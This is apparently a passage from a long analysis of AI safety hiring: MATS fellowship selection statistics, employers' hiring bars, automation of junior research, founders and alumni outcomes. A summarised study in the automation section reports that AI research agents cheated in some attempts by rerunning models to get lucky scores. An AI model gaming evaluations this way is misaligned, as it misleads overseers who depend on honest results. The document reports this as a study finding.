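| Winter 2026 | 55 | 0.264 | 0.167 | 0.12 |

The site's summary puts R² below 25% in every round, but two of the three figures are higher than that.

Small samples make all three look better than they are. The formula's weights are the ones that best fit these particular fellows, so they also fit accidents, such as a few people with doctorates happening to have generous mentors. Even random numbers would "explain" some of the variation, on average p/(n − 1) of it, where p is the number of predictors and n the number of fellows. Adjusted R² corrects for this:

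Adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

All three figures do fall below 25% after the correction, although the site doesn't mention making a correction. The winter 2024–25 predictors did slightly worse than random numbers would on average. The summer 2025 result is very unlikely to be chance, but random predictors would match or beat the winter 2026 result about one time in ten. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, an overview on the same site, gives smaller samples for the first two rounds (37 and 58), and if those are right, the inflation is slightly larger.

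Whatever accuracy selection had seems to have come mostly from reviewers' judgement. When MATS tested the four reviewers' scores alone, they explained 16% of the variation in summer 2025 and 18% in winter 2026, or about 12% in both after adjustment. Counts of the labels that a language model gave to skills in the same people's CVs explained about 5%, or 1% after adjustment. This comparison is unfavourable to the language model because it leaves out the fuller ratings that MATS built from such labels in summer 2026. According to the overview, the most consistent signal was the reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record, which helped predict both mentors' ratings and later publications.

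### Only the people who got in have ratings

An R² of 12% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, which may well understate how well selection scores predict performance across all applicants. Mentors rate only the applicants who were selected, and those applicants' selection scores differ much less than the scores of the whole pool. A score that barely varies can't predict much. Statisticians call this range restriction.

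The effect can be large. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance across all applicants, and a programme admits the top 5% by that score alone. Among those admitted, the correlation would be only 0.21, and R² would fall from 25% to about 4%. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.35 among fellows could correspond to about 0.7 among all applicants. This estimate is rough, because mentors also used tests and interviews, and nobody knows how strongly the reviewers' scores determined who got in.

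If the true correlation is between 0.35 and 0.7, the applicant who just missed would outperform a random fellow between 39% and 46% of the time. So uncertainty about accuracy matters less for people right at the cut than for people far below it. The site suggests that selection can at best identify applicants who are unlikely to succeed, and that fine ranking near the top is "largely guesswork". Its data can't test the first claim, since the people at the bottom never became fellows.

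The ratings are also imperfect measures of performance, which is another reason R² may be too low. If half the variation in ratings came from mentors' strictness or fellows' luck with projects, even a perfect selection score could explain only the other half. We don't know the real share, but other measures of success correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares those ratings with the grades that reviewers gave fellows' research plans. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three rounds, and the grades had almost no relation to later publications. Writing plans and doing day-to-day research may need different skills, in which case a programme can't select for "performance" as a single trait.

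Mentors' four ratings, on the other hand, are closely correlated. In *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of their variation. The site's explanation is a halo effect, in which a good impression in one respect raises the marks for the others. It's also possible that people who are good at one part of the work are usually good at the rest.

### The coding test

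In the same three rounds, applicants took a standard coding test from CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* finds that the test helped predict who got through selection (an AUC well above 0.5) but not how mentors later rated those fellows.

| Round | AUC for getting through | Correlation with average rating | Correlation with mission-alignment rating |
|---|---|---|---|
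| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | −0.29 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 | −0.14 |

Reviewers could see the coding scores in those rounds, so the scores are probably linked to selection partly because reviewers used them. The analysis also gives people caught cheating a score of zero, which strengthens the link if MATS then rejected them.

The site calls the test's lack of a link with ratings robust, and *MATS fellow selection* recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. Range restriction makes that conclusion less secure, because a useful test can look nearly useless when only the people admitted are measured. Suppose a programme admits the top 5% of applicants by a score that gives equal weight to a coding test and an unrelated measure of research judgement. If the combined score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among applicants,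 the coding test alone correlates at 0.35 among applicants, but only 0.07 among the people admitted.

Pooling the three real rounds gives a correlation of about −0.09 (95% interval roughly −0.23 to 0.06). That is a little worse than the imaginary test's correlation, so the real test probably deserved less weight than it got. It could still be worth using to sort thousands of applicants.

The correlation in the table's last column is harder to dismiss as chance, because it is negative in every round and averages about −0.25. Fellows who coded better tended to get lower marks for mission alignment. But selection can produce that pattern even if good coders in the applicant pool care as much about AI risk as everyone else. Applicants with poor coding scores need another strength to get in, and an obvious commitment to safety may be one, so the weak coders who are admitted would be unusually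 committed.

### An outside test, and referees

The data has no mentor ratings for the summer 2026 fellows, but MATS compared its composite score with results on a test it hadn't designed, a five-hour engineering task that 87 people completed for one large stream, which Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. The correlation was 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.26.

This is weak evidence against the composite. The 87 had all passed several earlier stages, so range restriction applies here too. Half of the composite also measures research skills, which may not help on an engineering task. But its two engineering components predicted scores little better, with correlations of 0.15 for software and 0.05 for machine learning. People with higher mathematics ratings were less likely to score in the top half, although mathematics was one of the better predictors of whom mentors wanted across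 the empirical track. The stream relied heavily on its own test. The people it made offers to averaged 31.8, compared with 22.2 for those it rejected after the test.

Referees' backgrounds show a similar mismatch between getting in and doing well. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* finds that summer 2026 applicants were more likely to make a mentor's list if they had a referee from an AI safety organisation, and likewise if they had an academic referee in AI. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* finds that, among 86 fellows from the previous round, those with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65, against 7.31 for the rest. But those with an academic AI referee averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the rest.

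The first difference is small enough to be chance. The second is near the edge of what chance would produce, and it's one of seven comparisons, so it may not appear again in another round. Having a referee from an AI safety organisation also added nothing to the prediction once it included the reviewers' scores, apparently because reviewers had already noticed whatever such a reference reveals.

### Are fellows getting better?

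In late 2025, commenters on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued about whether MATS fellows had improved. Ryan Kidd, who wrote the post, claimed that the bar had risen with every programme for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, replied that the quality of the median fellow had obviously fallen for several cohorts.

Kidd pointed to mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores, which he said had consistently increased, though he had no charts ready. Habryka thought recent fellows might be better machine-learning researchers but were worse contributors to the field. He claimed that by the end of a programme, half of them couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. He suspected that MATS was selecting for what it could measure, and that applicants were adapting to those measures.

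*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* has mentors' ratings for four rounds.

| Round | Fellows | Average rating | Share with 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

Kidd made his claim before the winter 2026 round began, and ratings from the three earlier rounds show neither a steady rise nor the decline that Habryka described. Ratings then rose in winter 2026 by more than chance would easily explain, although the site describes the whole series as "remarkably stable". The ratings don't cover the 2022 and 2023 cohorts, with which Habryka was comparing recent fellows.

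Habryka also suggested that ratings could have risen without fellows getting better, if MATS had recruited more mentors who wanted little besides machine-learning skill and then found them people who had it. He asked whether anyone had broken the ratings down by mentor. Kidd agreed that more and more mentors cared mainly about research execution rather than knowledge of AI safety strategy, but he considered this "a feature, not a bug". He thought Habryka had noticed a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and projects.

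Kidd thought, from his own experience, that the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He agreed that the average fellow spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, and he approved of the change. MATS had run strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows engaged with them. Another commenter suspected this would be hard to fix because fellows are competing for extension funding.

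A fellow who took part in both the fourth MATS cohort and the eighth, in summer 2025, partly supported Habryka. They had met people in the eighth who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but believed that most of the cohort was very concerned about it. They thought overall quality had perhaps fallen slightly, and recalled more deeply impressive people in the fourth cohort, but also more who were very incompetent.

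If that impression is right, the average may be the wrong way to judge a cohort. In a field where a few people produce most of the value, a cohort with three brilliant fellows and ten poor ones could achieve more than a uniformly competent one. Mentors' average ratings would barely reflect the difference, because a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room between a very good fellow and an exceptional one.

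Another commenter argued that cohorts would change because the first ones drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years but had never had a programme to apply to. Once those people had taken part, later and larger cohorts had to come from people newer to the subject.

### Which quality counts

Kidd and Habryka agree on more of the facts than their opening exchange suggests. Both think that technical skill now matters more in selection and that fellows now spend less time on the case for AI risk. They disagree about how much the field loses as a result.

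Kidd argues that fellows can pick up strategy and research taste on the job, and says most of the technical mentors Habryka respects agree. Habryka accepts that people can often learn these things, but doubts that it's wise to recruit people who don't care deeply about the risk from AI. People who share his worry point out that a fellowship can't control what its fellows do next, so someone indifferent to the risk may follow pay and prestige into a job making AI more capable. Others reply that curiosity and pride in the work also motivate people, and that someone can build good research tools without believing that AI threatens humanity.

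Habryka also thinks employers distort what programmes select for. Large, growing organisations mostly want people to carry out existing plans, so a programme that judges itself by placements will supply them, even if the field has a greater need for people who can lead. Kidd expects demand to move partly in Habryka's direction, since mentors may again value strategic knowledge as AI systems take over more of the experimental work.

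A MATS mentor who joined the thread didn't fully side with either of them. He wasn't convinced that concern about existential risk is the right test for technical researchers, and would rather find people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works. But he saw few such people at the latest poster session, where most projects looked shallow to him. He acknowledged that deep work is hard to finish in three months. He also blamed incentives as much as selection, since a project that others can easily judge does more for a fellow's career than a summer of thinking. He had started choosing people for his own stream who would be happy to sit and think.

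The right mix of qualities depends on what the field is short of. In a related discussion, one person argued that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so programmes should look for technical skill. Another replied that the field has few ideas likely to solve the problem. A strong engineer with no interest in AI risk could be very useful if the first person is right, but might add little if the second is, however high her ratings.

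Kidd also mentioned MATS's falling acceptance rate but said it wasn't counter-evidence by itself. Habryka answered that a falling rate was the premise of his argument, because it meant more people were competing to look good by MATS's measures. A rising rate would have been evidence against that argument.

Kidd and Habryka could both be right about the same cohort. Suppose a programme with 50 places and 1,000 applicants selects only on technical skill, and another 1,000 people then apply. The newcomers are just as skilled, but their average understanding of the risk is one standard deviation lower. In both groups, understanding is unrelated to skill. The acceptance rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. Fellows' average technical skill rises by 0.28 standard deviations, as Kidd would predict, and their average understanding of the risk falls by 0.5, as Habryka would predict. The acceptance rate would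 fall by the same amount if the newcomers understood the risk better than the original applicants.

A breakdown by mentor would help to separate improvement in the fellows from changes in who rates them, at least for mentors who have stayed for several years. MATS could also test Habryka's claim directly by giving each cohort an anonymous quiz on the case for AI risk, without access to the internet or a language model. A former fellow suggested a similar test for applicants, but applicants could prepare for it. Fellows would have little reason to prepare for the quiz if it had no effect on anyone's funding.

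The answer would affect whom a donor should pay to add. If technical skill matters most, the next people on mentors' lists are good candidates. If the field needs people who think hard about the risk itself, many of the best may have scored too low to reach a mentor, and filling extra places from the same lists would miss them. The theory track may be a partial exception, since most of the ranked applicants who got no offer in summer 2026 had chosen it.

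## What employers say sets the hiring bar

Employers decide whether there are jobs for the fellows whom mentors select. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, held 23 interviews to learn whom employers want and what stops them from hiring more people. The interviewees were hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks and government bodies. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. Most interviews were about technical work, so the findings on policy jobs come from fewer interviews.

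Teichman did every interview himself and wrote up his impressions mostly without counts, so when he reports that "organizations" want something, he could mean four of them or twenty. MATS also has a stake in the answer, since some of the interviewees' organisations probably hire its fellows or fund it. Even so, his main finding is that employers can't absorb many juniors, which is awkward for a training programme. He also found that employers trust a recommendation from a researcher they know above almost anything else. That finding suits MATS better, because a fellowship is a good place to earn such a recommendation.

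BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, reports similar findings in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. Hiring managers said they struggled to find people who care deeply about AI risk and can lead work independently. Employers don't seem to dismiss training, though. For *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) asked leaders of AI safety organisations how newcomers should build their skills, and they repeatedly named a few programmes. The field has around a thousand people, so the three groups of respondents probably overlap, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than three independent surveys would be.

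### How a shortage of supervisors raises the bar

Teichman's explanation starts with senior researchers, who can each supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, even when there's money to hire more. Organisations that can't spare time for training look for people who need hardly any, preferably experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute at once.

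Suppose a team lead has ten hours a week for supervision. An independent researcher needs two hours and a trainee needs five, so the lead can take on five independent researchers or two trainees. A trainee would have to produce two and a half times as much as an independent researcher to be an equally good use of the lead's time. Employers can therefore reject very able juniors without doubting their ability.

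The same shortage of supervision makes employers cautious, because a bad hire takes supervision away from someone else. They therefore rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants can work independently. If interviews pass 80% of those 20 and 30% of the rest, 40 people pass, and only 16 of them (40%) can work independently. A colleague who has worked with the applicants for months might also recommend 80% of the independent ones, but only 5% of the others. Then 16 of the 20 people recommended (80%) can work independently.

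That's good for employers but bad for capable people whom nobody in the field has worked with. Academic references don't help them much. One of Teichman's interviewees complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Teichman suggests that fellowship mentors write structured evaluations of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence.

Interviewees said that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Some nevertheless wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four to five times as many people. The better length depends on whether an employer has more trouble finding promising people or judging the ones it has found.

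A shortage of supervisors didn't limit hiring everywhere. Some larger organisations clearly had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them, so more senior researchers wouldn't help there. When AI companies need people to build safety methods into their products, they mostly reassign their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. Fellows can't easily learn that work outside the company, so training more of them does little to fill those jobs.

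The interviews don't rule out a shortage of good projects either. An employer with nothing useful left for juniors to do would also ask for senior people with ideas of their own. Some evidence against a shortage comes from Anthropic, where Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. But they were arguing for automating research, and a company with plenty of compute can pursue directions that a small nonprofit can't.

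### Why a fellowship might leave places empty

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the spring 2026 review of hiring and training, reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that a lack of places isn't the whole problem. Among the 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, at least a few did so despite plenty of applications. The review doesn't name them or give numbers, and the claim comes from its author's unpublished research.

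A programme with a relative standard fills its 50 places with the best 50 applicants, however good they are, while one with an absolute standard takes only people who are good enough. If 1,000 people apply to the second programme and only 35 meet its standard, it accepts 3.5% and leaves 15 places empty. Funding another place would then achieve nothing, but another applicant who met the standard would add a fellow. In a full programme, she would only take someone else's place. So another good applicant can be worth most to a programme that rejects nearly everyone.

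Empty places don't prove that good applicants are rare, though, because selection is imprecise, as the review points out. To see the possible effect, suppose in the earlier bell-curve model that 50 of the 1,000 applicants are good enough, and that the programme admits people only if its best estimate of their ability meets the standard. That estimate allows for noise in the scores, so if scores and ability have a correlation of 0.5, it puts an applicant only half as far above average as their score does.

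| Correlation between score and ability | Applicants good enough | Applicants the programme would admit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50 | Fewer than 1 |

Real programmes are probably not this strict, because then they would have no fellows. But a careful programme with noisy information can easily leave places empty while rejecting people who deserve them. It could check whether its bar is too high by admitting a few applicants from just below it and seeing how they do.

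Empty places are also compatible with a shortage of supervisors. A mentor may agree to take two fellows and then find only one who seems worth an hour or more of her week. The programme has a desk and a stipend for a second, but she prefers to spend the time on her own research. Her bar is absolute, but its height depends on how scarce her time is. Places can also stay empty because a mentor needs a rare combination of skills or a policy post requires a particular citizenship.

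Other programmes do run out of room, so empty places elsewhere don't represent the whole field. MATS, for example, had no room for 63 ranked applicants in summer 2026. The review suggests that programmes tell applicants they can't take that they met the bar, and pass them on to similar programmes at the interview stage. This would take very little effort if one programme has spare places and another has applicants it wants but can't take.

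### Hundreds of applicants and hardly anyone suitable

Generalist jobs, such as running operations or managing programmes, can attract as many applicants as fellowships do. One organisation received 670 applications for a special projects post. But the review reports, based on anecdotal information, that hardly any applicants for such posts meet employers' expectations. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists* similarly reports that research postings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other postings often attract only a few.

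Topaz (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, blames the shortage of generalists on the lack of a recognised career path. The field trains thousands of people a year for technical and policy research, but offers few programmes or credentials to people who would be better at running things. So ambitious juniors apply for research fellowships even when research doesn't suit them. This could make research programmes more oversubscribed and generalist jobs harder to fill.

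Christopher Clay made a similar argument in 2025, after about 30 hours of research. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for non-researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. Acceptance rates alone would suggest that the field needs generalists least.

Clay argues that selecting for research also affects who ends up running the field. People who get into fellowships are more likely to stay in AI safety, and some later move into management, policy or advocacy, where they may be relying on their second-best skill. He thinks someone at the 94th percentile for research who just misses a fellowship could well be at the 99th for government or advocacy work. That's optimistic for any one person, but if the two abilities were unrelated, about nine or ten of every 950 rejected applicants would be in the top 1% for advocacy, and programmes that select for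 research would miss them.

As an example of a management job, Clay compared a MATS alumnus who had become a research manager with an experienced technology manager who had an MBA. A commenter who has done a lot of hiring objected that they would choose the MATS alumnus, because a researcher can learn to manage people on the job, but a manager can't easily gain enough technical understanding to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed. He had taught mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, and all of them dropped out. Their argument is a good reason to want researchers managing research, but not to make people who run events or finance prove themselves as researchers first.

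"Generalist" also covers jobs with quite different markets. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field. Programme managers need to know more about AI safety, so employers tend to look for insiders. Senior operations staff are especially scarce. According to the review, employers mostly find juniors who care about the mission or experienced people who don't. Filling one senior operations post might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. But the leader of one small research organisation said finding operations staff was no longer a major difficulty after a referral led to a good hire.

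### Whether recruitment is the problem

Perhaps suitable people are applying and employers fail to recognise them. Many experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety have that impression. In interviews with 18 of them, who averaged 15 years of work experience, seven described the field's hiring as too cautious or questioned whether its caution still made sense. Some described organisations that would rather leave a post empty than risk choosing the wrong person. One had gone through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

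Some candidates thought their interviewers couldn't assess them. The interviews, which included seven people on the hiring side, produced eight accounts of experienced candidates facing interviewers who were still learning how to judge operations, communications or management. Job descriptions sometimes combined several unrelated roles. Some employers put commitment to the mission first, while others look for professional skill and assume that anyone who applies must care. A strong candidate can therefore be rejected by one organisation for lacking a quality that another barely considers.

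A commenter with experience in regulated financial firms linked this to risk aversion. He argued that without an agreed description of a good candidate, recruiters lack confidence in their decisions and favour people they already know. Financial firms accept that some hires will be bad and worry more about leaving jobs unfilled.

Whether that would suit AI safety depends on how much harm a bad hire does. Suppose a good hire produces one unit of value a month, and the job matters for the next two years. Today's best candidate has a 70% chance of working out, and searching for another eight months would raise that to 90%. Before subtracting the harm from a failed hire, hiring now produces 16.8 units on average and waiting produces 14.4. Waiting is better only if a failed hire does more than 12 units of harm, or more than a good hire produces in a year.

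A small organisation might believe it faces that much risk. Poor operations work can cause missed payroll or legal trouble, while a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. But eight months is hard to justify for a job where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

Recruiters complain that AI now writes many applications and that some candidates can't discuss the experience on their own CVs. One organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. This supports both sides, since the CVs were misleading but the work trials revealed the problem. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 applicants a round who looked ready to advance, which seems to conflict with reports that almost nobody is suitable. Many candidates may look good on paper and then fail a test,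 or employers may be using poor tests.

The professionals' accounts may also be one-sided. Most of them came to the interviewers through an earlier article about how hard it is to enter the field, which would attract people who were struggling to get in. They could be right about slow and confusing processes and still be wrong about whether they would have done the jobs well.

Poor recruitment could explain a high bar even where supervisors have time to spare. If so, better tests and quicker decisions would bring useful people into the field without a new training programme. If supervision is the limit, better recruitment would mostly change who gets the same few jobs. To find out which, an employer could offer short paid contracts to a few candidates it had narrowly rejected, and record their work and the hours spent supervising them.

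### What automation does to junior jobs

Employers have observed the supervision problem, but their views on automation are partly forecasts. The table separates the two, using Teichman's interviews and his later comments. MATS calls people who run experiments on established agendas Iterators, people who create new agendas Connectors, and people who manage or support others' work Amplifiers.

| Kind of work | What employers reported | What they expected |
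|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Technical employers want these people most | Less demand for junior technical work within two to five years |
| Connector | Less demand so far, because most organisations follow one founder's agenda | More valuable within two years, according to most technical organisations |
| Amplifier | Growing demand, especially in policy | More need for people who work well with others |
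| Software engineering | Senior engineers get much more from AI tools than juniors do | More need for people who can judge AI's work |

Automation might raise the hiring bar because a junior engineer with a powerful tool can create more work for her supervisor. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-generated code, but juniors more often accept it, and someone later has to rewrite the resulting "spaghetti code".

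The forecasts have no measured track record. When a reader asked how well the previous edition, from 2024, had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked, but that his impression was "directionally correct, but subject to change!" Knowing whom they struggled to hire last year doesn't give employers special knowledge of what AI will do in 2030.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in August 2026, partly tests these forecasts. In the experiment, teams of five AI agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception or giving in to a user's false belief. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them out and used the scores to choose what to try next. Each run lasted up to 48 hours. The researchers rejected any method that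 clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 human researchers each spent up to eight hours proposing methods. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. Their 30 ideas covered seven of those problems. On all seven, the agents' best method brought the model closer to a perfect score than the best human idea did, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans received $150 an hour.

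Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers, which can exaggerate the gap further. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

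Still, the result supports the expectation that employers will need fewer people to carry out well-defined experiments. The human participants had more experience than many fellowship applicants, and AI agents could already try hundreds of ideas cheaply. The study gives less support to the idea that humans will remain valuable for choosing research directions. The 30 runs that started from a human's idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own.

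All of this work was on problems with ready-made tests, so a computer could quickly score each attempt. The researchers caution that the results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to check, and that their participants may not represent the best people in the field. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same model to try to get a better score by chance. Someone still has to choose the tests, notice problems that have no test and check the agents' work, and these are mostly jobs for experienced people.

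Juniors usually get that experience by doing the work that agents are now learning to do. An employer could sensibly give a routine experiment to an agent that costs $4 an hour. But if every employer does so, fewer people may learn to supervise others, and the shortage of mentors in the earlier model could last longer. There's some evidence that newcomers can still get experience by working on the automation itself, since Chen and colleagues did their study during the Anthropic Fellows Program.

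### Founders as a source of jobs

Ryan Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that new organisations might absorb more people if existing employers can't. Part of his evidence is that applications to mentor at MATS are growing faster than the research workforce. At his growth rates, mentor applications would increase fivefold in four years, while the workforce would increase less than two-and-a-half-fold. He concludes that founders and training programmes are the main constraints on growth.

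Kidd thinks the field discourages potential founders. Researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to shared offices and advisers than founders do. People who worry about catastrophic risk also tend to be cautious, while founding an organisation takes a tolerance for risk. Funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. Kidd wants funders to invite proposals for new organisations and career advisers to treat founding as a standard career path. He acknowledges that many of his claims have less support than he would like, and that he has a conflict of interest as a founder.

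His growth figures show that the supply of people is outpacing jobs, but not that a shortage of founders is the reason. A new organisation needs supervisors too. If a senior researcher stops supervising four people to start an organisation that employs four, the field gains no places for juniors, at least at first. It gains more if the founder brings in managers from other industries, or hires senior people whose current employers won't let them expand their teams. Founders also need grants. The spring review cites an estimate of just 30 to 60 grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide, who already miss good opportunities because they lack time.

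Oliver Habryka, who also disputed Kidd's view of the quality of MATS fellows, doubted that the field needs founders to grow. He argued that large organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind could absorb plenty of people, though he thought the results would often be bad. He did want more organisations, but led by people who had shown good strategic judgement. He expected that many young people encouraged to found something "in AI safety" would end up selling training environments to AI companies, which he suspected would make things worse.

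Kidd replied that he knew of only two such startups from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. Counting organisations doesn't settle the argument, because a single harmful company or excellent nonprofit could have more effect than several small or mediocre nonprofits.

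Another commenter thought founders were most useful where nobody else was working on a problem. Someone who wants to do standard research on the inner workings of models can join an existing company, so a new one would add little unless it tried something different. On this view, founders add value more by opening up new kinds of work than by creating many jobs. That would help most if the field were short of good projects rather than supervisors.

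The spring review found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. Its author guesses that at most a few dozen organisations start each year and that perhaps only a few have much impact. She knows of no incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) that has published evidence of a shortage of promising founders. There may be enough promising founders but too little money and support for them. Incubators could make this clearer by publishing how many applicants they wanted to back but couldn't, and how many places they left unfilled because no applicant was good enough.

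## What happens to fellows and to the people turned away

MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished its programme before 2026 now work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program* gives an older figure of 80% "in alignment work". That page is a second-hand summary from when MATS had trained 213 researchers.

The fall from 80% to 75% may not mean much, because newer alumni have had less time to find work and make up a growing share of the total. If the 75% covers twice as many people as the 80% did, 70% of those added since are working in the field. But the newer label also includes security, which should have pushed the figure up. Neither figure comes with a definition, so it's unclear whether they include someone living on a short research grant or a doctoral student who writes one safety paper a year.

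An independent count found a similar result for other programmes. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay used LinkedIn to look up 647 people who had joined one of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits.

Clay treats the 80% as a rough indication. He used AI tools to extract the data and had no formal definition of AI safety work, so he was "eyeballing it a bit". People who have left the field may be less likely to list a fellowship on LinkedIn, which would make the figure too high. His data also includes current fellows, who are in AI safety by definition. If 100 of the 647 were still in a programme, the rate among the rest would be about 76%.

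One reader asked how many alumni work at the companies building the most advanced AI, since such a job might count against a fellowship. Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding those on safety teams.

In Clay's data, 11.1% of fellows stayed in the field by joining another fellowship. Among the larger programmes, the share ranged from 6.9% of MATS fellows to 20.2% of ERA fellows. Clay thought this looked inefficient, but a commenter replied that some people need six months to change careers and others need three. A second fellowship isn't a job, and in an oversubscribed programme it takes a place that someone else wanted.

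### Would they have got there anyway?

Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship and 75 of them are working in the field two years later. They were motivated and capable before they started, so perhaps 60 of the 75 would have got there anyway, through another programme, a doctorate or a direct application. The fellowship then made the difference for 15 people. If 12 of those 15 took jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone else, the field gained three workers, plus whatever the 12 do better than the people they displaced.

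The 75% placement rate doesn't measure how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, or how many of their jobs were newly created. It only sets an upper limit on the number of people the fellowship brought into the field. If 40 fellows are working in the field, the fellowship can't have brought in more than 40.

Displacement is more likely where employers can supervise only a few juniors. It's also likely at a company that uses its fellowship to recruit. Anthropic, for example, hires many of its fellows but would presumably have filled many of those jobs without a fellowship. A fellow who starts an organisation is less likely to displace anyone, although she may receive a grant that another founder wanted.

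### What alumni think MATS changed

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. The survey was completed by 72 alumni, or 46%. Of these respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The total of 78% is close to the other placement figures, but more than a third of that group were working on their own. The share among all alumni of these programmes could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were in the field, to 90%, if all of them were.

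Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS, most often as a post on the LessWrong forum. MATS asked whether the publication would have happened without the programme, and 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have. That percentage must be of a smaller group, since some respondents had published nothing. It is also a generous measure of MATS's effect, because it counts both answers together. Fewer said that MATS had brought publication forward by one to six months (14%) or by more than six months (10%), or had made the work much better (8%).

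MATS also asked about jobs. Just over half of respondents had applied for one and got past the first interview, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Only 8% said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. This is evidence that MATS helped its alumni compete for jobs, but rejected candidates might have done equally well with the same help.

Some answers were less favourable. One person probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS and wasn't sure the change was for the better. Another thought they would have become a stronger engineer by staying in their machine-learning job. 30% would have taken part without any stipend, which suggests that many fellows were already committed enough to look for another way into AI safety.

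Averages could also miss the most important effects. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, a safety organisation founded by MATS alumni, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". If that's right and Apollo's work is valuable, Apollo's founding could matter more than dozens of papers coming out slightly earlier.

MATS ran a newer survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents, and the unsigned selection site has some of the results. They cover how alumni think MATS helped them, but not what they would have done otherwise. Alumni most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). According to the site's summary, alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the last three counts are added together.

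A fellow who learns to run better experiments can do more for the field in any job, but a good reference may mainly change who gets a job that already exists, though it also helps the employer choose well.

The survey's employment figures are hard to believe. They show about 95% of respondents working at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier AI companies, so most respondents would have to be counted in both groups.

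### Anthropic's publication rate

In 2026, Business Today reported Anthropic's claim that more than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts had produced papers or public technical outputs. In a call for applications to its January 2027 cohort, Anthropic says that over 65% of more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship. The lower figure could be a sign of diminishing returns if Anthropic had to accept weaker fellows or give them less promising projects as the programme grew.

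But recent fellows have had less time to publish, and that alone could explain the fall. Anthropic's 2025 rounds were small, so most of the 200 probably started in 2026. If 50 fellows were in the earlier cohorts and 80% of them published, then 90 of the 150 newer fellows, or 60%, must have published for the overall rate to be 65%. If a quarter of the 150 haven't had time to finish a paper, the rate among the others is 80%, the same as in the earlier cohorts.

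The 2025 MATS survey suggests how much time can matter. This table groups respondents by the latest cohort they took part in.

| Latest MATS cohort | Respondents | Published since taking part |
|---|---|---|
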